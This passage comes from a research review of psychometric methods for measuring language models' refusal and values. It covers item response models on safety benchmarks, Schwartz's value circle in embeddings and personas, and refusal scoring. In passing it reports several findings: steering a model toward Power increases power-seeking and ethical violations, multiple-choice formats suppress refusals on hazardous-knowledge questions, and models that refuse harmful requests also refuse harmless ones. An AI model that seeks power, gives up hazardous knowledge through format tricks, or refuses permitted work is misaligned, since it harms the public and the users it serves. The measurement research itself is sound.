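A model with one factor for each of these types predicted hidden answers better than the best one-dimensional model, with a log-loss of 0.258 compared with 0.322 (see the earlier table).

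The factors for standard and contextual items correlated at 0.79, while the copyright factor correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, and much less on whether it classifies the request as harmful. They therefore repeated the comparison without the copyright items. Two dimensions still did better than one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, which raises the typical probability of the correct answer from about 75% to 76%. Much of the evidence against a single trait thus comes from the copyright items, which arguably measure something other than refusal.

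#### The developer comparison

If an item measures only the tendency to refuse harmful requests, two models with the same overall refusal score should be equally likely to pass it, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues tested this by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched models on the overall score, 13 of the 398 items still showed a difference between the two companies' models larger than chance would explain. When they matched models on separate standard, contextual and copyright scores, only one item did.

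The number of flagged items probably falls because the single score mixes different behaviours, so two models with equal totals are not really equal on the items in question. But the separate scores come from the same items that the comparison tests, so they can hide a real difference between the developers. The fall is also less steep, from 94 items to 50, under a looser cutoff that flags each item on its own at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20 at that cutoff.

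### How much the test settles

The one-dimensional two-parameter model has a log-loss of 0.470 because it fits poorly, even on the answers used to estimate it. Misfit in the table is −2 times the log-likelihood of those answers, calculated from the published information criteria.

| Statistical model | Misfit on known answers | Log-loss on hidden answers | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, equal discriminations | 16,200 | 0.330 | 21,066 |
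| One dimension, two-parameter | 24,052 | 0.470 | 32,961 |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 15,050 | 0.322 | 28,001 |
| Three named factors, equal discriminations | 12,599 | 0.263 | 19,110 |
| Three named factors, two-parameter | 11,629 | 0.258 | 22,183 |

The two-parameter model should fit the known answers at least as well as its restricted form with equal discriminations, but its misfit is about 50% larger. The priors in the fitting method are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the same problem in some of their own richer models and attributed it to failed optimisation. The three-parameter model, still with one dimension, closes 70% of the gap between 0.470 and 0.258.

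The evidence still counts against a single dimension after this correction. With equal discriminations throughout, going from one dimension to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. The three-factor model with equal discriminations also has a better BIC than the simplest one-dimensional model, which in turn has a better BIC than the three-factor two-parameter model.

A more serious limit is that the team hid single answers rather than whole models. When they predicted a hidden answer, they had already fitted the dimensions to most of that model's other answers, and often to those of closely related models. For example, the 81 models include Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with and without its reasoning hidden. The result therefore shows that several dimensions help to predict missing answers from models already in the table, but not that they would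 describe a new model. However, when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid whole models on a wider set of safety benchmarks, using one dimension also gave worse predictions than using more.

The items are also requests that a model passes or fails rather than value statements, so the number three and the names of the factors are not evidence about values. The method can still be used to test a pool of value items. Such a test should compare several dimensions with the best one-trait model available, since a badly fitted one is easy to outperform. Naming the factors in advance also helps, for example by using Schwartz's four higher-order groups. The three named factors predicted better than three exploratory ones and needed 1,039 parameters instead of 2,631. The analyst should then leave out one group of items at a time, in case a single unusual group, like the copyright items, supplies most of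 the evidence for extra dimensions.

If anything, a single trait should be less likely to explain models' answers about values than their refusals, because developers broadly agree on how a model should respond when someone asks for help with a crime, but not on whether it should prefer tradition or novelty.

### Ranking models without a single attribute

Defenders of composite scores can accept all this and still use them, because a composite can be a useful summary even if no single attribute lies behind it, just as a price index summarises many prices. Stewart and colleagues grant that a mixed score can rank overall safety, and that this is sometimes enough. They object to concluding from such a score that a higher-ranked model is safer in some particular respect.

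Composite measures of ability rank models fairly consistently. *Messier* (2026) fitted a one-dimensional model with equal discriminations to a collection of agent tasks and compared its ranking with the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, which uses a different mix of benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 across 74 models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the rankings from ten benchmarks agreed with one another at a median of 0.81.

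Some other evidence for single scales is weaker than it looks. Spagliardi and colleagues found that estimated safety ability put models in almost the same order as the plain share of safe answers, with correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks. But a two-parameter model estimates ability solely from a weighted total of the answers, with each item weighted by its discrimination. This total will usually agree closely with an unweighted one, even if the items measure several related traits. The team acknowledges that safety "might not constitute a single latent trait".

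Composite scores work best when models that score high on one part also score high on the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests with a third that rewards answering harmless ones. Strict models tend to do badly on the third. A short test of 25 items reproduced the combined ranking at 0.79, and at 0.96 after they reversed the third benchmark's scores.

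Values that form a circle are the worst case for a composite score. If eight items are spaced evenly around the circle, a model that leans towards one point rates the items near that point higher and those opposite correspondingly lower, so its total does not change. The total reflects only the general factor, which may be just a habit of giving high ratings. Reversing the scores of four neighbouring items recovers a ranking, but only along one axis of the circle. That ranking could still be useful to someone who cares about that axis, such as openness versus conservation.

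### One score plus a map

The latent space item response model, which Minjeong Jeon and colleagues published in 2021, keeps an overall score and adds a description of what it leaves out. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, applied it to benchmark results, placing language models and items on the same two-dimensional map:

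P(correct) = σ(θ + β − distance)

Here θ is the language model's overall level, β is the item's easiness, and the distance is between the model and the item on the map. If θ is 1 and β is 0, a model has a 73% chance on an item at its own position and a 27% chance on an item two units away. Two models with the same θ can therefore succeed on different items, which a one-trait statistical model rules out.

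The team fitted this to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Items often lay close together on the map because they had the same correct answer, such as "Yes". In one task, a model called BgGPT correctly answered all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". A second model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Models that always give the same reply would produce these results, so part of the map reflects a response tendency and has little to do with reasoning.

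Luo and colleagues then added a separate term for how well each model does on items with a given correct answer. Some rankings changed a lot depending on whether the score included this term. A version of Phi-3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had totals only 14 correct answers apart, but on 2,158 items just one of the two was right. They ranked 396th and 344th when the score included the term, and 814th and 97th when it didn't.

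It is unclear which ranking is better. In a separate experiment, the team ranked 17 models by scoring multiple-choice answers in two ways, by option label and by option text. When they fitted a similar correction for response tendency to the label scores and excluded that tendency from the ranking, agreement between the two methods fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Removing an estimated response tendency therefore doesn't necessarily bring a score closer to what the researcher wants to measure.

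The map does capture something beyond these tendencies. In a subset of 100 language models, the team started from a statistical model that already let each language model vary by task and correct answer. Adding the map lowered the log-loss on hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332, and the loss fell in all ten overlapping sets of hidden answers. As with HarmBench, the hidden answers came from known models.

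This approach gives each language model three numbers, an overall score and two coordinates, so it is more a compromise in how to report results than a defence of one trait. It could suit value questionnaires, because the overall score might capture a general tendency to give high ratings while the items follow Schwartz's order around the map, if models share that order. Luo and colleagues applied it only to questions with right answers, and ratings on a six-point scale would need a version with several thresholds per item.

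## The view that models reproduce Schwartz's circle of human values

If Schwartz's theory holds for language models as it does for people, describing the models' values takes at least two dimensions, and the values should fall in a known order around a circle. The order makes this a more specific prediction than a number of factors alone.

The best argument for this view is that models learn from human text, where people often defend their choices and treat some aims as compatible and others as conflicting. Someone who praises an old custom may also praise obedience, and someone who wants adventure may complain about rules. Learning these links helps a model predict the next word. Later training might then shift several values at once. For example, rewarding a model for concern for the user could also raise its ratings of other kinds of concern and lower its ratings of power, because it has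 learned that these values are connected.

Rozen and colleagues consider an explanation of this kind but point out that earlier studies had found values in newspapers and social media, not necessarily the relations between values that the theory predicts. A text can present several sides of a dilemma, whereas a person tends to settle such conflicts over time. They suggest that models may detect the relations because models process words in context, but leave open whether this happens in the first stage of training or later.

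"Reproducing the circle" can mean three different things:

- **The circle appears in the meaning of the items.** A model treats statements about tradition and obedience as similar, and statements about tradition and novelty as opposed.
- **The circle appears in one model's answers under many personas.** When the model answers as a lover of tradition, it also rates obedience highly and novelty low.
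- **The circle appears in the differences between models.** Models that rate tradition higher than other models do also rate obedience higher and novelty lower.

Only differences between models are direct evidence of how many dimensions separate them. A psychology student can learn to draw the circle without changing her values. Similarly, models could all have learned it perfectly and still give identical ratings.

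### The circle in the meaning of the items

Pellert and colleagues looked for the circle in embeddings of the 57 PVQ-RR items instead of asking a model for ratings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers treated each position in the list as a respondent and the number at that position as that respondent's answer to the item, which gave them a response matrix to analyse in the usual way.

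The raw embeddings of nearly all the items are similar because the items share wording and grammar, and opposed values do not correlate negatively. The team removed what the embeddings had in common by subtracting the average of all 57 from each one, which in this matrix is the same as centring. This guarantees some negative correlations, since each "respondent's" adjusted answers add up to zero, but it does not determine which values are opposed.

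After this step, the values formed a rough circle on a scaling map. Across the 171 pairs of the nineteen values, similarities in the best embedding model correlated at 0.74 with the correlations in human answers, accounting for 55% of the variance. When the team rotated the map to match the human one, the two agreed at 0.88 on the first axis and 0.82 on the second, which conventionally counts as fair similarity. Items for the same value were also about as consistent with each other as they are in human answers. Random numbers used in place of the embeddings did not show this consistency.

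The questionnaire is freely available online, so the models may have seen it in training, possibly along with the theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they didn't hint to the models that the aim was to reconstruct the circle. But a model wouldn't need a hint to reproduce the circle if its training text often discussed certain items together.

A test with ordinary text is less open to this objection. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. The 20 models with reliable output chose the reference value 68% of the time. Of their errors, 50.9% were neighbours of the reference value on the circle, against 24.4% expected by chance, and 6.4% were opposite values, against 10.8% by chance. The chance rates come from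 shuffling each model's wrong answers while keeping its overall preference for certain labels. The most frequent confusions also appeared in the 611 texts where two human annotators had independently chosen the reference value.

Some of these confusions do not fit a circle well, because distance on a circle is the same in both directions. Models labelled 29.5% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence, but only 2.9% of the Benevolence texts as Universalism. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence. Such errors could also affect questionnaire answers. A model that interprets a statement about equal treatment for everyone as one about kindness to friends will tend to rate the two values alike, so they will look closer than they would in the answers of a respondent who could tell them apart.

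#### Directions inside a model

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the circle in a model's internal activity. They collected replies to real user questions and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, mark which replies expressed a given value. They then calculated a direction for the value by subtracting the average internal activity in the unmarked replies from the average in the marked ones. They did this once with an instruction to prioritise the value and once without, then took the axis the two directions shared.

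In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance across the axes for the ten values. Ten unrelated directions would give about 22%, so the values are far from independent inside this model. Separate clusters could also produce two strong components, so the team compared the arrangement with the theoretical circle. The four higher-order groups matched it moderately well, with an R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.6 to 0.7. The ten separate values matched it better than random arrangements do.

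The directions also affect what the model does. Adding a direction to the model's activity raised its English questionnaire ratings of the target value by an average of 1.9 points on the six-point scale when the direction came from replies without the instruction, and 2.4 points when it came from replies with the instruction. On MACHIAVELLI, a test of choices in text-based games, pushing the model towards Power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and pushing it towards Benevolence reduced both.

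Part of the arrangement may come from the labelling. If GPT-4o-mini marks the same reply as expressing both Universalism and Benevolence, the directions for those two values share data and will point the same way. The circle would then partly reflect which values GPT-4o-mini tends to label together.

### The circle in one model's personas

Rozen and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to six models released in 2023 and 2024. Each model answered 300 times under each of five prompts, and the team ran the whole experiment at two temperatures (settings for how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). The prompts were:

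- basic: the questionnaire's instructions and nothing else
- demographic: answer as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby
- character: answer as a person whom the model had itself described in two or three sentences
- name: answer as someone with a given title and surname
- value anchor: answer as a person who holds a stated value, such as "obeying all rules and laws"

For each model and prompt, the team correlated the nineteen values across the 300 runs, mapped them using multidimensional scaling, and rotated the map to match the human map from 49 cultural groups. The table gives the remaining misfit at the higher temperature.

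| Model | Basic | Demographic | Character | Name | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

A misfit of 0 is a perfect match. The anchored maps correlated with the human map at 0.87 to 0.95, which is consistent with misfit being one minus the squared correlation. On that scale, nineteen randomly placed points would have a misfit of about 0.9, so GPT-4's map under the basic prompt was hardly better than chance.

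The basic prompt failed because the models barely varied from run to run and gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first and caring for close others 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first. Correlations across near-identical runs reflect mostly noise, so this failure is weak evidence about whether the circle would appear among respondents who differ from one another.

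#### How anchoring works

The anchored value got the highest score, its neighbours also scored high, and scores fell steadily with distance around the circle. In all of the six models except Gemma 2 9B, the averaged scores looked much like a cosine curve.

A wave of this kind is enough to produce a circle. Suppose a persona anchored at angle φ rates a value at angle θ in proportion to cos(θ − φ), and the anchors are evenly spaced. Then the correlation between two values across the personas is the cosine of the angle between them, as in the earlier example of eight items on a circle.

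#### Does the prompt supply the structure?

The obvious objection is that the researchers built the circle into the experiment. They took the anchors from the Best-Worst Refined Values scale, another questionnaire for the same nineteen values, so their respondents were spread around the whole circle before the test began. If the 300 runs were divided equally among nineteen anchors, each anchor had about 16 runs, and the matrix contained closer to nineteen distinct respondents than 300.

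The number of dimensions depends on the choice of anchors. With only two anchors at opposite points, such as Benevolence and Power, the same cosine rule would make nearly every pair of values correlate at +1 or −1, and an analyst would find a single factor.

However, the prompt alone does not produce the circle. A model that merely followed the instruction would raise the anchored value and leave the other eighteen unchanged. Every pair of values would then correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, and no circle would appear. As Rozen and colleagues note, the anchor mentions only one value, so the model has to infer what a person with that value would think about the others. It probably does this using the same knowledge that the embeddings contain, applied consistently across a whole questionnaire.

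The best evidence against the objection comes from prompts that name no value. Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details than with anchors, Gemma 2 9B did almost as well with surnames as with anchors, and GPT-4 did equally well with anchors and with characters it had written. The characters' descriptions often imply values (one might be "passionate about her career"), but a surname implies much less. The effect isn't reliable, though, since the same surnames gave a misfit of 0.57 in both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B.

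A model's answers under a persona can also fit the circle while misrepresenting real people. *Value Portrait* compared GPT-4o's answers under demographic personas with a European survey of 37,498 people. The male persona scored 0.51 higher than the female one on Conformity, 0.58 higher on Tradition and 0.37 lower on Self-Direction. This pattern fits the theory, which places Conformity and Tradition next to each other and Self-Direction opposite them. But the men and women in the survey differed by no more than 0.11 on any of the three values, so GPT-4o seems to have applied a stereotype.

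In the same study, telling GPT-4o to favour one value did not always raise that value most. Prompts for Universalism, Power, Hedonism and Self-Direction did, but a prompt for Benevolence raised Benevolence by only 0.11 and Security, which is not next to it on the circle, by 1.08. GPT-4o's Benevolence score was already high, which may have left little room for an increase, but that would not explain why Security rose so much.

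### Repeated runs without a persona

A model can also give varied answers without a persona if the task allows it. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models rank 140 statements written to cover Schwartz's nineteen values, ten times at each of two temperatures. Ranking forces trade-offs between the statements. For each model, they used the variation between runs to place the statements in a three-dimensional space, then compared that space with one built from the rankings of 35 people.

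Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, gave the same ranking every time, so there was no variation to analyse. For the other models, distances between statements correlated with the human distances at −0.04 to 0.18. Paraphrasing the prompt had a large effect on GPT-5.1, whose average rankings under the old and new wording correlated at only 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other.

This is weak evidence against the circle. The study compared the models with three human viewpoints found in this small sample rather than with Schwartz's circle itself. The human space also reflects what people with each viewpoint rank highly, whereas principal component analysis normally removes a model's average ranking and keeps only the variation between runs. The mismatch may therefore come partly from comparing two different things. Still, the study shows that there may be little structure to find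 when one model answers as itself.

### The circle in differences between models

A direct test would have many models answer Schwartz items without personas, then fit Browne's circular model or a multidimensional item response model to their answers. No published study appears to have done this. *Measure what Matters* (2025), one of the closest studies, fitted a six-factor multidimensional item response model, but to the answers of personas on a personality test.

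Zhang and colleagues surveyed enough models (106), but they converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values, so they assumed those dimensions instead of testing them. Some of the resulting profiles fit the circle better than others. GPT-4.1 scored highest on Stimulation, Hedonism and Self-Direction, which are neighbours on the circle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on Stimulation, Achievement and Conformity, although Stimulation and Conformity are opposed in the theory.

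The same team described social or economic pressure in the prompt and measured how far each value moved. Power, Stimulation and Hedonism moved most, and Universalism and Benevolence least. They connect this pattern to the circle, but the theory predicts that when one value goes up, its opposite should go down. A difference in how easily values move is compatible with that prediction but does not test it.

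#### What the 44 models in Value Portrait show

*Value Portrait* has the most useful data for a rough check, because it publishes scores on all ten values for 44 models without personas. Its items are replies to real questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. The researchers assigned a reply to a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' scores for that value on the 21-item PVQ. The models then rated the same replies, and the researchers centred their scores.

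Correlating the published scores across the 44 models gives the figures below.

| Pair of values | Place on the circle | Average scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, Universalism | neighbours | 0.42, 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Achievement, Power | neighbours | −0.25, −0.15 | 0.69 |
| Universalism, Self-Direction | neighbours | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Hedonism, Achievement | neighbours | −0.09, −0.25 | 0.14 |
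| Security, Conformity | neighbours | 0.29, 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Stimulation, Hedonism | neighbours | 0.07, −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Conformity, Tradition | neighbours | 0.05, −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Tradition, Benevolence | neighbours | −0.32, 0.42 | −0.49 |
| Self-Direction, Stimulation | neighbours | 0.27, 0.07 | −0.56 |
| Power, Security | neighbours | −0.15, 0.29 | −0.66 |
| Security, Self-Direction | opposites | 0.29, 0.27 | 0.60 |
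| Stimulation, Conformity | opposites | 0.07, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hedonism, Tradition | opposites | −0.09, −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Achievement, Benevolence | opposites | −0.25, 0.42 | −0.75 |
| Power, Universalism | opposites | −0.15, 0.22 | −0.84 |

Models' answers clearly show the opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Power and Achievement rise together, and they fall as Universalism and Benevolence rise. The answers do not show the opposition between openness and conservation. Models that score higher on Security also score higher on Self-Direction, and Conformity barely correlates with Tradition. Neighbouring values on the circle correlate at 0.04 on average and opposite values at −0.19, whereas ten evenly spaced values on a perfect circle would give 0.81 and −1. Uneven spacing could weaken some of the correlations between neighbours, but it would not make Security and Self-Direction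 correlate positively.

#### Strong and flat profiles

A simpler pattern accounts for most of the table. Suppose all the models share one profile and differ mainly in how strongly they express it:

score of model m on value v = sₘpᵥ + remainder

Here pᵥ is the value's place in the shared profile and sₘ is how strongly the model expresses that profile. Two values will then correlate positively across models if both are high or both are low in the profile, and negatively if one is high and the other low. A value near zero will correlate weakly with all the others. All eight pairs in which both averages are clearly above or below zero fit this pattern, with correlations of at least 0.49 in absolute value. Conformity, Hedonism and Stimulation have averages close to zero, and of the seven pairs that include one of them, all but Self-Direction and Stimulation have correlations of 0.14 or less in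 absolute value.

*Value Portrait* reports that, within a model family, smaller models tend to give all ten values similar scores, while larger ones have more pronounced preferences. The variance across the ten values rises from 0.002 in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.249 with 14 billion, and from 0.011 to 0.079 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. The very smallest models don't follow this pattern. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters has a variance of 0.113 and an unusual profile, with Stimulation at the top and Universalism at the bottom. Extended reasoning also often strengthens parts of the shared profile. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons first, its Benevolence score rises from 0.65 to 0.95 and its Self-Direction score from 0.40 to 0.71.

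If strength is the main difference between these models, one dimension would describe much of the variation between them, but that dimension would not be a value. It could reflect how well a model distinguishes between the items, or how often it uses the ends of the rating scale. Centring a model's ratings does not remove this dimension, because centring leaves their spread unchanged.

These correlations are only a rough check. Many of the 44 models are closely related, including three versions of GPT-4o, so there are fewer than 44 independent respondents. The value scores also share items. For example, one reply about cooking correlates with both Power and Benevolence in people, so it can push both scores in the same direction even though the two values are supposed to conflict. A circle could also still exist underneath the differences in strength, as it can underneath a general factor,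 but checking would require the models' answers to individual items. However, Ye and colleagues, who looked for value factors specific to models, reported that Schwartz's groups fitted models' answers poorly.

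## The view that refusal and self-presentation explain most differences

The *Value Portrait* scores fit an account in which models share one value profile and differ mainly in how strongly they express it. Strength of expression is one kind of response tendency, and a broader version of this account holds that models differ mainly in whether and how they answer, and much less in which values they favour.

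Two habits could have such wide effects. One is refusal, which means declining to answer a question or carry out a request. The other is self-presentation, the way a model describes itself, including whether it claims to have feelings and whether it picks answers that make it look good. Either habit would enter the response matrix like this:

answer to item i = item average + cᵢt + value part + noise

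Here t is the strength of the habit in a given model, and cᵢ is how far the habit moves the answer to item i. If the cᵢ are large, t will be the first factor and will look like a general trait, so researchers can't use the size of the first factor to distinguish a habit from a trait. Better evidence for a habit is that the factor also appears in questions unrelated to values, or that it shrinks when researchers change the answer format or ask the model to answer as someone else.

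### Refusal in safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest factor analysis of refusal, testing 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated one ability per model for each benchmark, then factor-analysed the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly. They preferred three factors, which explained 77%.

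| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model as judge |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | truthful answers | similarity to reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | trained classifier |
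| Contextual harm | AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | handling possible harm in context | string matching |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and each correlated with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which is what a general tendency to refuse would produce. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to how strictly models refuse.

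This analysis assumes that each item measures only the ability its benchmark was built for. To check this, the team fitted a multidimensional item response model directly to 5,055 items and let every item load on every dimension. When they allowed only one dimension, that dimension was refusal strictness. HarmBench items loaded on it at 0.92 on average, SORRY-Bench items at 0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard items at −0.64. Adding dimensions still improved predictions for hidden models, as the earlier figures showed.

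Refusal strictness is therefore the best single number for describing these models, but this depends heavily on the benchmarks. Seven of the eight benchmarks give models credit either for refusing or for not refusing, and a factor explains more variance when more of the tests measure it. A collection with seven tests of truthfulness and one of refusal would probably have a different first factor. Value questionnaires contain hardly any harmful requests, so the 47% doesn't show how much refusal matters there.

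#### Is refusal one habit?

The separate factor for contextual harm may partly reflect the scoring. AdvBench rewards refusing harmful requests, as HarmBench does, yet it shares a factor with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark that uses string matching. This method searches a reply for typical refusal phrases, so it can misclassify replies because of a model's style. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), string matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% by judgment of the whole reply, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, string matching gave a lower rate than judgment, 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because the model refuses in a conversational way. Two benchmarks scored by string matching could therefore correlate because models differ in their opening phrases. With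 only two such benchmarks, the data can't separate this explanation from a real difference in how models handle harm.

Some refusals come from the service around a model rather than from the model itself. In the same study, an input filter blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts before they reached Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790. A refusal factor estimated through a company's interface therefore mixes the two kinds of refusal.

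Refusals also differ inside a model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a distinct direction in internal activity for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals based on a missing ability or an unclear request. But pushing the model along any of these directions had much the same effect. It refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. This could explain why refusal looks like one factor in a model's answers even though the model represents several kinds internally.

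When a model responds to a value questionnaire with the statement that it has no personal values, the response may be more like a refusal over a missing ability than a refusal to explain how to make a weapon, because the stated reason is something the model lacks. How often a model refuses harmful requests on HarmBench might then be a poor predictor of whether it will rate statements about tradition or pleasure.

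### The answer format

Most value questionnaires ask for only a number, which removes many refusals. The clearest evidence comes from *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which gave models the same questions about hazardous knowledge in open form and as multiple choice. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused in open form, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

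Opinion questions show a similar but less complete effect. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that models often declined questions from opinion surveys, and that nearly all declined less often when the instructions were stricter about requiring a fixed format. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge how offensive texts were. When the prompt let them respond freely, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of the time. Models tended to refuse less when the prompt required an answer.

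Outright refusal can't explain much of the variation in a study where nearly every cell of the response matrix contains a number. But a tendency to avoid such questions might still affect which number a model gives. For example, a model that avoids claiming any values might rate everything near the middle of the scale.

### Separating refusal from opinion

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) separately estimated models' tendency to decline questions and the opinions in their answers. They wrote 105 political statements on subjects such as taxes, abortion and patriotism, and asked six models how far they agreed with each. They used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3.2 model, each in its original form and in two versions that the team had fine-tuned and instructed to take liberal or conservative positions. Another model, Mistral-Small, sorted each free-text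 reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

The statistical model has two stages:

1. A two-parameter logistic model predicts whether a model declines a statement. The position θ is its general tendency to decline.
2. A generalized partial credit model, an item response model for ordered answers, uses only the replies that took a position. Here θ runs from liberal to conservative.

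| Model | Share of replies that declined to answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 92.6% |
| GPT-3.5, liberal | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5, conservative | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, liberal | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, conservative | 12.6% |

The liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 almost never decline to answer, so they are very close on the first scale, but they are far apart on the second. An analysis that reported only refusal would miss this difference.

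However, these results are weak evidence that refusal dominates among models in general. The team produced most of the contrast itself by training four of the six models to take sides. The response matrix has 630 rows, but these are 105 repeated runs of each model, so there are only six different respondents.

Wachter and colleagues also conclude that unmodified models are less ideological than earlier studies reported, because they avoid taking sides and the answers they do give are fairly balanced. The avoidance is well supported for GPT-3.5, but the claim of balance rests on very few answers, since a model that declines 92.6% of the time takes a position on only about 8 of the 105 statements in each run. Those are also the statements it was most willing to answer, so its answers may not represent what it would say about the others.

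### Refusals that depend on the topic

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, found that refusals by two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, were far from even across subjects and viewpoints. If refusal is a general habit, a model that refuses often should do so fairly evenly. Each model answered 126 political questions under nine conditions, which combined three personas (none, liberal or conservative) with three kinds of argument in the prompt (none, liberal or conservative). Llama often refused when told to answer as a conservative, particularly on socially contentious topics. Gemma adopted both personas readily and seldom refused.

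Kabir coded liberal answers as 1, conservative answers as 0 and refusals as missing, then used a multidimensional item response model to estimate a political position for each condition. The method comes from political science, where researchers use it to estimate legislators' positions from their votes. *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT* reports that its estimates for legislators correlated at 0.98 with a standard measure on the main dimension. This checks the statistics but does not show that the positions mean the same thing for a language model. A position estimated from Llama's conservative answers also leaves out the questions it refused to answer as a conservative.

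In a factor analysis of Gemma's answers, the first factor explained 58% of the variance before rotation and 37% after it. Eight factors explained all of the variance, but a table with nine rows, one for each condition, can yield at most eight factors. The respondents were one model under different instructions, so a strong liberal–conservative factor mostly reflects the liberal and conservative instructions.

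Kabir argues that some refusals come from a lack of ability rather than a safety rule. A separate program can extract recurring patterns, called features, from a model's internal activity, and Gemma had about seven times as many active features per statement as Llama. When Kabir switched off 71 political features in Gemma, its refusals rose sharply on most topics. Gemma also sometimes stopped following instructions, so the intervention may have damaged the model more generally. But if the argument is even partly right, a refusal factor would mix caution with competence, and two models could have the same score for different reasons.

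### How scoring a refusal changes the factors

An analyst has to put something in the response matrix when a model refuses. The choice can create a factor where there was none. Suppose a fifth of the models refuse every item, and the others give answers that are completely uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst records every refusal as the number c, the covariance between two items is

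r(1 − r)(μᵢ − c)(μⱼ − c)

where r is the share of models that refuse, and μᵢ and μⱼ are the two items' averages among the models that answer. Take three items on a six-point scale: care and fairness, which both average 5, and wealth, which averages 2.

| How the analyst records a refusal | Care and fairness | Care and wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating (1) | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Midpoint (3.5) | 0.31 | −0.31 |
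| Missing, leaving out models that refuse | 0 | 0 |

Scoring refusals as the lowest rating makes every pair of items correlate positively, so a general factor appears. This factor only separates models that answer from models that don't, although it looks like a trait of caring about everything.

When refusals are recorded as the midpoint of the scale, items answered on the same side of the midpoint correlate positively, and items answered on opposite sides correlate negatively. Care and wealth then look like opposed values, as in Schwartz's theory, although the models that answered show no such opposition. A model recorded at the midpoint on every item has a flat profile, so this is the same pattern that a mix of strong and flat profiles produces.

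A middle rating is also ambiguous. According to research reviewed by Wachter and colleagues, some people choose it because they hold a moderate view, while others are undecided, find the question unclear or do not want to reveal their opinion. Choosing it is therefore different from declining to answer, and Wachter and colleagues did not offer a middle option.

Treating refusals as missing avoids both artificial factors, but it biases the results if models refuse for reasons connected with what they would have answered. Kabir's results and *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) both suggest that they sometimes do. *Behavioral Coherence* had Llama 3.1 8B answer a questionnaire on a sensitive topic as 627 personas. The model refused completely at least once for 107 of them, and more often for personas who were aged 15 to 18, were very religious or had not finished high school. Leaving out those personas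 would also leave out much of the variation that a study of religious values needs.

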